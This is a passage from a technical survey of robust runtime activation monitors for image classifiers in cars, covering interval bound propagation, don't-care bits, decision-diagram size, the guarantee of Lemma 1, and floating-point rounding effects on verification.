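Here the robust monitors look like the ordinary one with a buffer of 0.2 or 0.4, because no ReLU switches in either neighbourhood and so both inputs have estimates of the same width. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan define the older kind of buffer as one small constant, which engineers tune by hand and apply to every neuron. A perturbation estimate gives each neuron its own buffer, derived from the weights. The buffer can also differ between training inputs, because a ReLU that stays inactive throughout the neighbourhood passes on an interval of width zero. A training input in the middle of a neuron's range can therefore set the upper limit if its estimate is wide enough. With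 IBP, ReLU never widens an interval, so when the perturbation is applied to the input, the limits of neuron $j$ move by at most the $j$-th entry of $|W^{(k)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\Delta\mathbf{1}$.

### Words with don't-care bits

An on-off monitor needs bits, but an interval may lie on both sides of the threshold $c_j$. Cheng therefore uses a rule with three outcomes:

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l_j > c_j, \\ 0 & \text{if } u_j \le c_j, \\ - & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

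The dash is a don't-care bit, which matches both 0 and 1. It appears exactly when the neuron is unstable with respect to its threshold. The function word2set then replaces the dashes with every combination of 0s and 1s, and the monitor adds all the resulting words to its record. A word with $m$ don't-care bits expands into $2^m$ ordinary words.

For the training input $(1.0, 0.5)$ and thresholds at zero, the IBP intervals $[0.6, 1.4]$ and $[-0.1, 0.7]$ give the word $(1, -)$, which expands into 10 and 11. The exact intervals $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $[0.1, 0.5]$ give $(1, 1)$. The second training input gives $(1, 1)$ with either method. The record is therefore {10, 11} with IBP and {11} with exact bounds.

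A lower bound that is slightly too low enlarges the min-max box only slightly, but if it crosses an on-off threshold, the extra word can let the on-off monitor accept any value below that threshold. For example, the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ is far from both training inputs and produces $z = (1.0, -0.7)$, whose word is 10. The on-off monitor built with IBP accepts this input, while the min-max monitor built with IBP rejects it because −0.7 is below the limit of −0.1.

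The expansion also ignores relations between neurons. Suppose one neuron exceeds its threshold only when another does not. Both bits are then don't-care bits, and the expansion adds four words to the record although the network can produce at most three of them. Tighter intervals cannot remove the impossible word, since the rule handles each neuron separately.

### More than one bit per neuron

Finer ranges limit the damage from an interval that barely crosses a threshold. Cheng extends the construction to several bits per neuron and works out the case of two, with three thresholds $c_{j1} < c_{j2} < c_{j3}$:

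$$b_j = \begin{cases} 11 & \text{if } v_j > c_{j3}, \\ 10 & \text{if } c_{j3} \ge v_j \ge c_{j2}, \\ 01 & \text{if } c_{j2} > v_j > c_{j1}, \\ 00 & \text{if } c_{j1} \ge v_j, \end{cases}$$

where $v_j$ is the neuron's value. An interval has no gaps, so the ranges it touches are always adjacent. Four runs contain one range, three contain two, two contain three, and one contains all four, which makes ten. The ranges of the two bounds determine which run applies.

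| Range of $l_j$ | $u_j$ in 00 | $u_j$ in 01 | $u_j$ in 10 | $u_j$ in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | {00} | {00, 01} | {00, 01, 10} | all four |
| 01 | | {01} | {01, 10} | {01, 10, 11} |
| 10 | | | {10} | {10, 11} |
| 11 | | | | {11} |

Suppose both neurons in the small network have the thresholds −0.5, 0 and 1. The IBP interval $[-0.1, 0.7]$ for $z_2$ gives the codes {01, 10}, and the second training input gives {10, 11}. Neither set contains 00, the code for values of −0.5 and below, so the monitor warns on the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $z_2$ is −0.7.

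The monitor stores every word that takes one code from each neuron's set. Cheng's example has three neurons with the sets {00, 01}, {01, 10, 11} and {10}, so there are $2 \times 3 \times 1 = 6$ words of six bits each. A BDD doesn't have to list them. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the first and second bit of neuron $i$. The first set contains exactly the codes that start with 0, which is the condition $\neg p_1$. The second contains every code except 00, so at least one of its bits must be 1. The third requires a 1 followed by a 0. Together they form the formula

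$$\neg p_1 \land (p_2 \lor q_2) \land p_3 \land \neg q_3.$$

The bit $q_1$ does not occur, and the diagram needs only five tests. The run {01, 10}, in which the two bits must differ, takes three nodes, the most of any of the ten runs. The diagram for one training input therefore never has more than $3d_k$ nodes.

With suitable thresholds, the two-bit monitor reproduces both simpler designs. To obtain an ordinary min-max monitor, Cheng sets $c_{j3}$ to the neuron's highest training value, $c_{j2}$ to its lowest and $c_{j1}$ to $-\infty$. Every training input then gets the code 10 at every neuron, so the record contains a single word, and any value outside the box gets a different code. The robust version needs different thresholds because the perturbation estimate of the input with the highest value usually extends above that value, which would produce the set {10, 11} and admit arbitrarily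 large values. Setting $c_{j2}$ to the lowest lower bound and $c_{j3}$ to the highest upper bound avoids this, but finding these bounds requires a first pass.

To reproduce the on-off monitor, Cheng sets $c_{j1}$ to $-\infty$ and $c_{j3}$ to $\infty$, so only $c_{j2}$ matters. The two monitors then differ only when a value equals the threshold, which the on-off monitor codes as "off" and the two-bit monitor as "on". This matters after a ReLU, where every suppressed neuron has the value zero. With $c_{j2} = 0$, suppressed and active neurons would get the same code. Setting $c_{j3} = 0$ and the other two thresholds below zero gives them different codes.

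Two-bit codes also cause a problem for monitors that tolerate a certain number of flipped bits. The codes 01 and 10 differ in two bits although their ranges are neighbours, while 00 and 10, whose ranges are further apart, differ in only one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that the number of differing bits therefore loses its physical meaning. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses three bits per neuron instead, with the codes 000, 001, 011 and 111, so neighbouring ranges always differ in one bit. Each bit records whether the value exceeds one threshold, so the three-way rule applies to each bit directly.

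### How large the decision diagram can become

Cheng states that word2set causes no exponential growth if a BDD stores the words. For example, the word $(1, -, -, 0)$ stands for four words but needs only the formula $b_1 \land \neg b_4$. The claim is correct for a single word. Each further don't-care bit makes the diagram smaller, because Cheng, Wu and colleagues build the diagram by adding one condition per bit and leave out the condition for a don't-care bit.

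A monitor contains the union over the whole training set, and Cheng does not analyse this union. Without don't-care bits, $N$ words produce at most $N$ nodes at each of the $d_k$ levels. For 60,000 training inputs and 40 neurons, the limit is 2.4 million nodes. This limit does not hold with don't-care bits, because the diagram must represent which stored words still match the bits read so far, and many different subsets can match.

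The order in which a BDD tests the bits can greatly affect its size. A standard example from the theory of BDDs has 40 neurons and 20 words, where word $i$ has a 1 at positions $i$ and $20 + i$ and don't-care bits everywhere else. If the diagram tests the bits in their natural order, it must distinguish every combination of the first 20 bits, and it needs 2,097,150 nodes. If it tests bits 1 and 21 first, then 2 and 22, and so on, it needs 40. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend reordering the variables before deployment to shrink the diagram, but finding the best order is NP-complete, and for some sets every order gives a large diagram.

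The example is extreme, since 38 of the 40 bits in each word are don't-care bits, and the monitor would be useless because it accepts 99.7% of all possible words. If the bounds are so loose that even one training input has only don't-care bits, the record contains every word, and the BDD shrinks to a single node that always accepts. The diagram is also manageable when the bounds are tight, because two don't-care bits per word raise the ceiling on its node count only fourfold. Ten raise it by a factor of 1,024, to about 2.5 billion nodes. The actual diagram may be far smaller, but Cheng reports no sizes.

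The original on-off monitor provides indirect evidence that unions of many words with don't-care bits can be practical for 40 neurons. To tolerate flipped bits, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka replace each bit in turn with a don't-care bit and take the union of the results. They built monitors for handwritten digits that tolerate two flips among 40 neurons, which turns each recorded word into 821 words. However, their method treats all bits and training inputs alike, which gives the set a regular structure. Perturbation estimates put the don't-care bits in different places for different inputs, so the resulting diagrams may be harder to compress.

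BDDs have a practical limit of about 200 variables, so a monitor can cover about 100 neurons at two bits each, or about 66 at three bits each. For large layers, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka select neurons by the size of the derivative of the class's output with respect to each neuron. They kept a quarter of the 84 neurons for the traffic-sign network. Leaving a neuron out has the same effect as giving it a don't-care bit in every word.

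The limit is a rule of thumb, because a diagram's size depends on the set it stores and the order of the variables as well as the number of variables. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory with 84 neurons, but Cheng, Wu and colleagues later encoded a layer of 84 neurons with at least two variables each. Neither group used words with don't-care bits from perturbation estimates, so it is still unknown whether a robust monitor of that size would fit in memory.

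A monitor can also work without a BDD. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a detector that keeps all its words in an array on a graphics processor and compares a new word with every row in parallel. This design could handle don't-care bits if each row had a second string of bits marking the positions to compare. For 60,000 training inputs and 40 neurons, the array would take 600 kilobytes with both strings, however many don't-care bits there are. But each query must go through the entire array.

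### One record per class, several boxes per record

A classifier's monitor can keep one record per class. The loop then adds each estimate to the record for the training input's class, and at runtime the monitor checks only the record for the class the network predicts. If a perturbation within $\Delta$ changes the predicted class, the monitor checks a record that may not contain the estimate.

Bounds on the output layer can fix this. A class can win somewhere in the neighbourhood only if its upper bound is at least as high as every other class's lower bound. To cover all possible predictions, the monitor can add the estimate to the record of each class that passes this test. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the small network are the scores of two classes, the exact bounds $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $[0.1, 0.5]$ rule out the second class. The IBP bounds $[0.6, 1.4]$ and $[-0.1, 0.7]$ do not, so IBP would enlarge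 the second class's record unnecessarily.

A single box may also contain large empty regions. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the feature vectors of each class with k-means clustering and fit one box to each group. They increase the number of groups until the improvement in fit falls below a chosen threshold. The robust version can use the same groups, as long as each training input's entire estimate goes into one of the boxes.

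Boxing each group of feature vectors separately helps less when the monitor must be robust. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five feature vectors in two dimensions, where two boxes around two groups take up 12.5% of the area of a single box around all five. If every estimate extended 0.1 beyond its feature vector in each direction, the share would rise to 35%, because the same margin enlarges a small box proportionally more.

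However, perturbation estimates keep boxes from becoming useless. Wu and colleagues warn that a group with only one feature vector produces a box that accepts only that vector. In a robust monitor, this box is still as large as the perturbation estimate. A monitor could even keep a separate box for every training input, which would avoid all the empty space between estimates. With 60,000 inputs and 84 neurons, it would store about ten million numbers, or 40 megabytes at four bytes each, and make up to ten million comparisons per image.

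Newer monitors use different features for grouping inputs and for building boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues group training inputs by their patterns of active neurons and build boxes from more detailed features. In convolutional layers, these features include each channel's highest and lowest value and the fraction of positions where it is active. Bounds on these features follow easily from the neuron bounds. For example, the active fraction is at least the share of positions with a positive lower bound. But Yahiaoui and colleagues also divide the highest and lowest values by the length of the vector they form, and bounding this quotient would loosen the bounds somewhat.

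### Costs before and after deployment

The extra work, all done before deployment, is one perturbation estimate per training input, plus the larger union if the monitor uses a BDD. At runtime the input is known exactly, so Cheng sets $\Delta$ to zero, and $l_j$ and $u_j$ both equal the neuron's value. The monitor then compares the ordinary feature vector with the record as before. This takes at most $2d_k$ comparisons for one box, and a BDD query still follows a single path regardless of the number of nodes.

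The bounds could instead be computed at runtime. The monitor would bound the neighbourhood of each new input and warn only if these bounds did not overlap the ordinary record. It would also not warn about an input within $\Delta$ of a training input, because that training input would lie in the new input's neighbourhood. But it would have to run bound propagation for every camera image, whereas Cheng's construction runs it only once per training input.

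Measurements by Henzinger and colleagues on ordinary monitors indicate how long monitoring takes at runtime. For 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a box monitor on four layers took 2 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds per image, and an on-off monitor on one layer took 17 seconds, or 1.7 milliseconds per image. By comparison, a camera that delivers ten images a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each. Building the records from 60,000 training images took 8 seconds for the box monitor and 48 seconds for the on-off monitor. Grouping the feature vectors for the boxes took about 159 seconds.

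Engineers can save the estimates and reuse them when they try other thresholds or groupings. Wu and colleagues built 480 ordinary monitors this way from feature vectors they had extracted once. Changing $\Delta$, the perturbed layer, or any weights up to the monitored layer requires new estimates. Later layers can change freely, so Cheng, Wu and colleagues retrain only those layers to keep their existing monitor valid.

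## What is guaranteed and what is not

A monitor built from perturbation estimates comes with one guarantee, which Cheng states as Lemma 1. Suppose a robust monitor with perturbed layer $k_p$ and radius $\Delta$ warns on a new input $v'$. Then no training input $v$ satisfies

$$|\mathcal{G}^{k_p}_j(v') - \mathcal{G}^{k_p}_j(v)| \le \Delta \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d_{k_p}.$$

Equivalently, the monitor raises no alarm on any input within $\Delta$ of some training input at layer $k_p$. If $k_p = 0$, every pixel of the new image must be within $\Delta$ of the same pixel in one particular training image. The lemma therefore doesn't cover an image in which a speck of dirt strongly changes ten pixels.

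### Why the lemma holds

Cheng justifies the lemma only briefly, by noting that the record already accounts for every perturbation within $\Delta$. A full proof takes one line. Suppose $v'$ lies within $\Delta$ of the training input $v$, and let $w = \mathcal{G}^{k_p}(v')$. For a min-max monitor and every neuron $j$,

$$L_j \;\le\; l_j \;\le\; \mathcal{G}^{k_p+1 \to k}_j(w) = \mathcal{G}^k_j(v') \;\le\; u_j \;\le\; U_j .$$

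The bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$ enclose the middle term because they are sound and $w$ is in the neighbourhood of $v$. The equality holds because the car runs the same network that the engineers used to build the monitor. The outer inequalities hold because merging can only lower $L_j$ and raise $U_j$. The value therefore lies within the stored limits, so the monitor does not warn.

The argument for on-off monitors is similar. If $l_j > c_j$, the neuron's value also exceeds $c_j$, so its bit is 1, as in the stored word. If $u_j \le c_j$, both bits are 0. Otherwise, the stored bit is a don't-care bit, which matches either value. The new word is therefore among those that word2set added. With two bits per neuron, the value lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, so its code is in the range from the code of $l_j$ to the code of $u_j$.

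Each premise can fail in practice. If the bounds in the small network come from random sampling, the highest $z_1$ found near the training input $(1.0, 0.5)$ will almost certainly be below 1.2. The input $(1.1, 0.6)$, where $z_1$ is 1.2, can then cause a warning even though it is within $\Delta = 0.1$ of the training input. The lemma still holds if the bounds are too wide.

If engineers trim the record, for example by discarding the most extreme 1% of estimates to get a smaller box, merging no longer only adds to the record, and the neighbourhoods they cut into lose their guarantee. The lemma also covers only the training inputs used to build the record. If the record leaves out misclassified training images, an exact copy of one can trigger a warning.

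The third premise fails if anyone retrains, prunes or compresses the layers up to $k$ after building the monitor, or if the car resizes or normalises its camera images differently from the training pipeline. In either case, the stored bounds were computed for a different function from the one the car runs.

### What does not follow from it

Cheng concludes that the robust monitor focuses on inputs distant from the training data. Every warning concerns an input more than $\Delta$ away from that data, but many distant inputs cause no warning. Lemma 1 does not rule this out, because a monitor that never warns satisfies it for every $\Delta$.

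In the small network, the exact record for the training inputs $(1.0, 0.5)$ and $(1.2, 0.3)$ is the box $[0.4, 1.2] \times [0.1, 0.9]$. The input $(1.25, 0.55)$ differs from each of them by 0.25 in one coordinate, which is $2.5\Delta$. It produces $z = (1.1, 0.8)$, which the robust monitor accepts and the ordinary one rejects. The absence of a warning from the robust monitor therefore does not show that an input is close to a training input.

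A better record would not always help, because the network discards information. The inputs $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(-9, 11)$ both produce $z = (2.0, 0.3)$, since the second ReLU returns zero for both and the first depends only on their sum. If $(0.5, 1.5)$ were a training input, any monitor of this layer that raises no warnings on its training data would also accept $(-9, 11)$. Guaranteeing that the monitor warns on certain inputs requires a different construction.

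The monitor's silence also doesn't show that the network's output is right. The original on-off monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka flagged a significant portion of misclassifications, but not all. A robust monitor is certain to miss some. If an attacker changes each pixel of a training image by at most $\Delta$ and the network then misclassifies it, Lemma 1 with $k_p = 0$ proves that the monitor stays silent.

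Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the scores of two classes. The training input $(1.2, 0.3)$ has scores $(0.6, 0.7)$ and belongs to class 2. The input $(1.11, 0.275)$ is within $\Delta$ of it, but its scores are $(0.55, 0.52)$, so the network assigns it to class 1. The ordinary monitor warns because 0.55 is below its lower limit of 0.6. The robust monitor's lower limit is 0.4, so it accepts the input.

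Keeping a separate record for each class can catch this attack. The record for class 1, built from $(1.0, 0.5)$ alone, has a lower bound of 0.8 for $z_1$, so the monitor rejects the input. This breaks the lemma, because the monitor now warns within $\Delta$ of a training input. Storing each estimate under every class the network could predict nearby restores the lemma, but the monitor then misses the attack, as any monitor must if it guarantees no warnings in a neighbourhood containing the attack.

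Cullen and colleagues make the same point about certificates of robustness, which prove that a classifier's answer stays the same near a given input. The certified answer can still be wrong, and the input can itself be an adversarial image. They also warn that an attacker can use certificates to decide where to search. Similarly, an attacker who has the training images and knows $\Delta$ knows a region in which no change can trigger the monitor.

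Finally, the lemma doesn't make the monitor's verdicts stable everywhere. With the exact record, the input $(1.29, 0.5)$ gives $z_2 = 0.88$ and passes, while $(1.31, 0.5)$ gives 0.92 and causes a warning. The two inputs differ by only 0.02, but neither lies within $\Delta$ of a training input. Enlarging the record moves its edge outwards without removing it. Every monitor that accepts some inputs and rejects others has such an edge, because the verdict must change somewhere on any path from an accepted input to a rejected one.

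### Checking stability at runtime

The guarantee already implies some stability close to the training data. If an input is at distance $d < \Delta$ from a training input, any change of up to $\Delta - d$ leaves it within $\Delta$ of that training input, so the monitor still raises no warning. But the monitor can't compute $d$, because it stores limits or words instead of the training inputs.

To test stability at an arbitrary input, the monitor can compute a perturbation estimate for that input at runtime and compare the whole estimate with the record. A min-max monitor then has three possible verdicts:

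- **stably accepted** if $L_j \le l_j$ and $u_j \le U_j$ for every neuron $j$
- **stably rejected** if $u_j < L_j$ or $l_j > U_j$ for at least one neuron $j$
- **undecided** otherwise

If every interval lies within the stored limits, so does every feature vector that a perturbation could produce. If one neuron's interval lies entirely outside its limits, that neuron triggers a warning under every perturbation. Two inputs with opposite stable verdicts differ by more than $2\Delta$ in at least one coordinate. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would lie in both neighbourhoods, and the monitor would have to both accept and reject it.

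An on-off monitor converts the estimate into a word with don't-care bits. The input is stably accepted if the record contains all the words that match it and stably rejected if the record contains none of them. In a BDD, the query follows both edges at each don't-care bit, so it may visit every node instead of following a single path.

The table below applies the min-max test to the small network. Both the record and the runtime estimates use IBP with $\Delta = 0.1$, so the limits are $[0.2, 1.4]$ for $z_1$ and $[-0.1, 1.1]$ for $z_2$.

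| Input | Bounds on $z_1$ | Bounds on $z_2$ | Verdict | True behaviour within $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | [0.6, 1.4] | [−0.1, 0.7] | stably accepted | always accepted |
| (1.25, 0.55) | [0.7, 1.5] | [0.4, 1.2] | undecided | always accepted |
| (1.4, 0.5) | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.7, 1.5] | undecided | mixed |
| (0.5, 0.5) | [0.6, 1.2] | [−0.9, −0.3] | stably rejected | always rejected |

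The input $(1.4, 0.5)$ is undecided because it lies on the edge of the record. The input $(1.25, 0.55)$ is undecided only because IBP's bounds are loose, since the exact ranges $[0.9, 1.3]$ and $[0.6, 1.0]$ fit inside the record. Exact ranges would always show whether an input is stably accepted, but not always whether it is stably rejected. Different perturbations may push different neurons past their limits, so an input can be undecided even though the monitor would reject it under every perturbation.

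The extra computation is the smaller drawback. IBP makes the layers up to $k$ take roughly three times as long, and linear relaxations take much longer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, timed GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on five small image classifiers. It took between 92 and 547 milliseconds per image, and on four of the five it exceeded the 100 milliseconds available at ten frames a second.

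Murray's own method took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change anywhere. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) considers such methods ideal for runtime use because the constant can be calculated in advance. A monitor for a ReLU network can use the same idea with the weight product from the previous section, $\rho = |W^{(k)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\Delta\mathbf{1}$, whose entries limit how far a perturbation of the input can move each neuron. Engineers can compute $\rho$ once, and at runtime the monitor replaces $l_j$ and $u_j$ with the neuron's value minus and plus $\rho_j$, which takes almost no time. These intervals are at least as wide as those from IBP, so they can leave more inputs undecided.

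The larger drawback is having to decide what the car should do with an undecided input. In the first three rows of the table, both ReLUs stay active, so all the estimates have the same width. The record extends beyond the training values by exactly as much as each estimate extends beyond its own feature vector. An input that keeps both ReLUs active is therefore stably accepted only if its feature vector lies in the ordinary monitor's box, $[0.6, 1.0] \times [0.3, 0.7]$. If the car treats "undecided" as a warning, the ordinary monitor's false alarms return. If it gives no warning, it will accept some inputs that it would reject after a tiny change.

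Classifiers that certify their own answers at runtime have the same difficulty. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposed judging each input by how far it can be perturbed without changing the network's answer. The networks in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) return an extra class when they cannot certify an answer, with little overhead. The system then needs a fallback for those inputs, and *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies attackers who trigger the fallback on purpose.

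*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) uses a weaker check that needs no bounds. It tests robustness only on pairs of inputs that occur at runtime. For an activation monitor, this would mean looking for two frames within $\Delta$ of each other that received different verdicts. Finding such a pair proves that the monitor is unstable there, but finding none doesn't guarantee that it is stable on frames the camera never recorded.

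### Limits computed on one machine and checked on another

The proof of Lemma 1 treats the network as a function on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24} + 2$. Adding 1 and 1 first, then $2^{24}$, gives $2^{24} + 2$, but starting with $2^{24}$ and adding 1 twice gives $2^{24}$, because each addition rounds back to $2^{24}$.

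*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this sum to show that interval bounds can miss the value a deployed network computes. If interval arithmetic adds the two ones first, every step is exact and the interval is the single point $2^{24} + 2$. This interval is theoretically sound because it contains the true sum, but it is not practically sound because a machine that adds the ones to $2^{24}$ one at a time gets $2^{24}$. Linear relaxations and zonotopes have the same weakness because they also evaluate sums in some order. Parallel hardware may change the order between runs.

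To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues planted backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier. The backdoors contain sums like the one above and make the network give wrong answers when it computes with a certain precision or order of additions. The same network classified 98.11% or 0.11% of the test images correctly, depending on the environment. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one backdoor was active when the network processed images one at a time but not when it processed ten at a time.

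None of the ten verifier configurations detected the backdoor that depends on precision or the best hidden of the three that depend on order. That order-dependent backdoor did not become active in any tested environment, but a sound verifier would have to allow for it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs for which two verifiers gave unsound results. Murray later found false certificates for three normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. His search found none at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. After he added large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic, it found false certificates for 24 of the 9,549 certified digit images, although the network's accuracy had barely changed. Nobody builds an ordinary perception network this way, and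 rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny.

Rounding matters for a monitor because engineers compute the limits on one machine and the car checks them on another. Even if the hardware is the same, the order of additions can differ, because engineers may process training images in large batches while the car processes one frame at a time.

The ordinary min-max monitor has no margin for rounding errors, because the training image that set a limit may produce a slightly larger or smaller value on the car's computer. A box over 84 neurons has 168 limits. If rounding errors raise and lower values equally often, the images that set these limits could cross up to about half of them on the car's computer. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm on its own training data, which violates even its basic guarantee.

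In a robust monitor, training images normally lie well inside the limits, and IBP's bounds are usually loose enough to absorb rounding errors even at the edge of the neighbourhood. Neurons that stay inactive throughout training are an exception. Their upper limit is zero after the ReLU, so a rounding error that turns a slightly negative sum positive triggers a warning.

One way to restore the guarantee is to compute the bounds with the car's precision, rounding rules and order of additions. Szász and colleagues prove that, for sums, interval arithmetic done this way contains the result the car computes. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines interval analysis this way for whole networks, with a fixed order of summation. But the car must then add numbers in the same order every time, which rules out much of the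 parallel software that makes networks fast.

The other way is to widen the limits by the largest possible rounding error. For a sum of $n$ products, Murray uses a bound that holds for every order of addition. The relative error is at most

$$\gamma_n = (1 + \mathrm{u})^n - 1,$$

measured against the sum of the products' absolute values, where $\mathrm{u}$ is $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Let $a^{(i)}$ contain the largest absolute value of each neuron at layer $i$ over the neighbourhood, and let $e^{(i)}$ bound the difference between the car's values and the exact ones. If we count the bias as one more product and leave out underflow, which adds far less, the errors in a ReLU network with $k_p = 0$ satisfy

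$$e^{(i)} = |W^{(i)}|\,e^{(i-1)} + \gamma_{n+1}\Big(|W^{(i)}|\,(a^{(i-1)} + e^{(i-1)}) + |b^{(i)}|\Big), \qquad e^{(0)} = 0,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to layer $i$. The first term carries earlier errors forward, and the second adds the new ones. Storing $l_j - e^{(k)}_j$ and $u_j + e^{(k)}_j$, with $l_j$ and $u_j$ themselves rounded outwards, makes Lemma 1 hold on any machine that follows the standard rules in 32-bit arithmetic.

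In the small network the widening is about $10^{-6}$. For a layer that takes a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, $n$ is 3,072 and $\gamma_n$ is about 0.00018. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and $\Delta$ is one grey level (1/255), the rounding term from the weights is at most 5% of the IBP radius at that layer. In 16-bit arithmetic $\gamma_n$ is about 3.5, and the same term could be almost 900 times the IBP radius. Many accelerators add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

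Accounting for rounding can also cancel the advantage of tighter bounds. On a classifier of small colour photographs, GPUPoly verified 41.26% of the test images in real arithmetic. When Murray accounted for 32-bit rounding, using a method that still underestimates the errors, that share fell to 3.00%. The share verified by his own Lipschitz-based method fell only from 35.95% to 27.52%. Accounting for 64-bit rounding lowered neither share.

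Some operations need separate treatment. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the activation function SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, is not monotone in 32-bit arithmetic. It returns 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input. The IBP rule that maps $[l, u]$ to $[\sigma(l), \sigma(u)]$ is therefore unsound for SoftSign, but it remains sound for ReLU, which involves no rounding. Fast convolution algorithms such as Winograd's do more than reorder a sum, so $\gamma_n$ does not cover them.

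In principle, engineers could directly verify the program that runs in the car. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of them and incorrect verdicts for 3%. For now, widening the limits is more practical for a ReLU network in 32-bit arithmetic.

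## Choosing the size and the place of the perturbation

The guarantee covers only inputs within $\Delta$ of a training input, so $\Delta$ must be large enough for images from the road to fall within that distance. It must also be small enough that the bounds still exclude some activations, and tighter bounds allow a larger $\Delta$. In the on-off monitor for the small network, with thresholds at zero and training inputs $(1.0, 0.5)$ and $(1.2, 0.3)$, IBP turns both bits of the second training input into don't-care bits once $\Delta$ reaches 0.175. At that $\Delta$ and above, the monitor never warns. With exact bounds, this happens only at 0.35. In a deep network, where IBP intervals can be hundreds of times too wide, the usable range of $\Delta$ shrinks much further.

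### How few test images lie near a training image

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between every pair of handwritten digit images with the same label, using the largest difference in any pixel. For every digit, even the two closest images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised the radius to 0.2, or 51 grey levels out of 255, and the neighbourhoods still contained none of the test images.

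The distances are large because a single pixel can determine them. If a pen stroke moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels turn from black to white and the distance comes close to its maximum of 1. Camera images have the same problem. If a car drives past the same spot a few centimetres further left, its camera records every edge on slightly different pixels.

A proof that a classifier's predicted class stays the same also requires a radius smaller than the distance to the nearest misclassified image. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the network classifies an image only 0.2 away from a training image of a 1 as an 8. A monitor doesn't have this restriction, because its bounds remain valid even if the neighbourhood contains misclassified images. Engineers could choose a $\Delta$ above 0.2, but a larger $\Delta$ would also make the record larger.

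Lemma 1 covers none of the test images at a radius of 0.2, so it cannot rule out false alarms on new scenes. With independent pixel changes at the input, it mostly covers repeated recordings of a training scene by a stationary camera. A monitor can still accept test images that the lemma does not cover, because its record accepts far more than the neighbourhoods of its training inputs.

### Regions defined by activation patterns

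Geng and colleagues respond to the empty neighbourhoods by describing each class through its neuron activity. A class's activation pattern consists of two sets: the neurons that are active for at least a fraction $\delta$ of its training images, and those that are inactive for at least the same fraction. An input follows the pattern if it activates every neuron in the first set and none in the second. All other neurons can be active or inactive. In the terms used for on-off monitors, a pattern is a single word with don't-care bits that covers all hidden layers.

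With $\delta = 1$, a pattern contains only neurons that behaved the same way for every training image of the class. In the results of Geng and colleagues, totaled over all ten digits, 97.5% of the 10,000 test images follow their own class's pattern, and there are 208 cases of an image following another class's pattern. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.99 makes the patterns stricter by adding neurons, which reduces the share of images that follow their own class's pattern to 78% and the cases of a wrong pattern to 24. At 0.95, the share is 29%.

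The stricter patterns are easier to verify. For the digit 1 and $\delta = 0.99$, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1, however far the input is from the training data. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1. Marabou also confirmed that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once, which is not true at $\delta = 1$.

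For harder data, Geng and colleagues consider only the inputs that both match a pattern and lie within a neighbourhood. They chose seven small colour photographs for which the competition had already produced misclassified images nearby. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual one, and with $\delta = 0.9$, they ruled out one particular wrong answer for three of the seven. No pattern with $\delta = 1$ existed for these photographs.

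The later paper looks for patterns that are no stricter than the proof requires. Its basic algorithm starts from the full pattern and releases one neuron at a time. After each release it calls the verifier, and it puts the neuron back if the proof fails or takes longer than five minutes. For the digit 0, this cut the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised the share of test images covered from 71.5% to 98.8%. Coverage for the digits 1 and 4 reached 98.6% and 97.5%. The algorithm needs one call for each neuron in the pattern, over 700 in each case. A variant that releases random groups of neurons needed only 25 to 33 calls and still covered about 93% of the test images. For VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, the proof was infeasible, so Geng and colleagues could only use misclassified images to estimate which neurons matter.

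A proven pattern would add less to a monitor than one might expect from these numbers. The proof establishes the network's answer, which the monitor can already read from the output. It doesn't establish that the image shows a 1, since it covers every possible input, including random noise that happens to follow the pattern. It also doesn't prevent false alarms after small changes, because a neuron close to its threshold can flip just as it can in an on-off monitor. Patterns with $\delta < 1$ even reject some of their own training images.

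The coverage figures still help in choosing a perturbation. New images of a digit are far from the training images in pixels but mostly agree with them on the neurons that the class has in common. This is a reason to measure closeness at a hidden layer.

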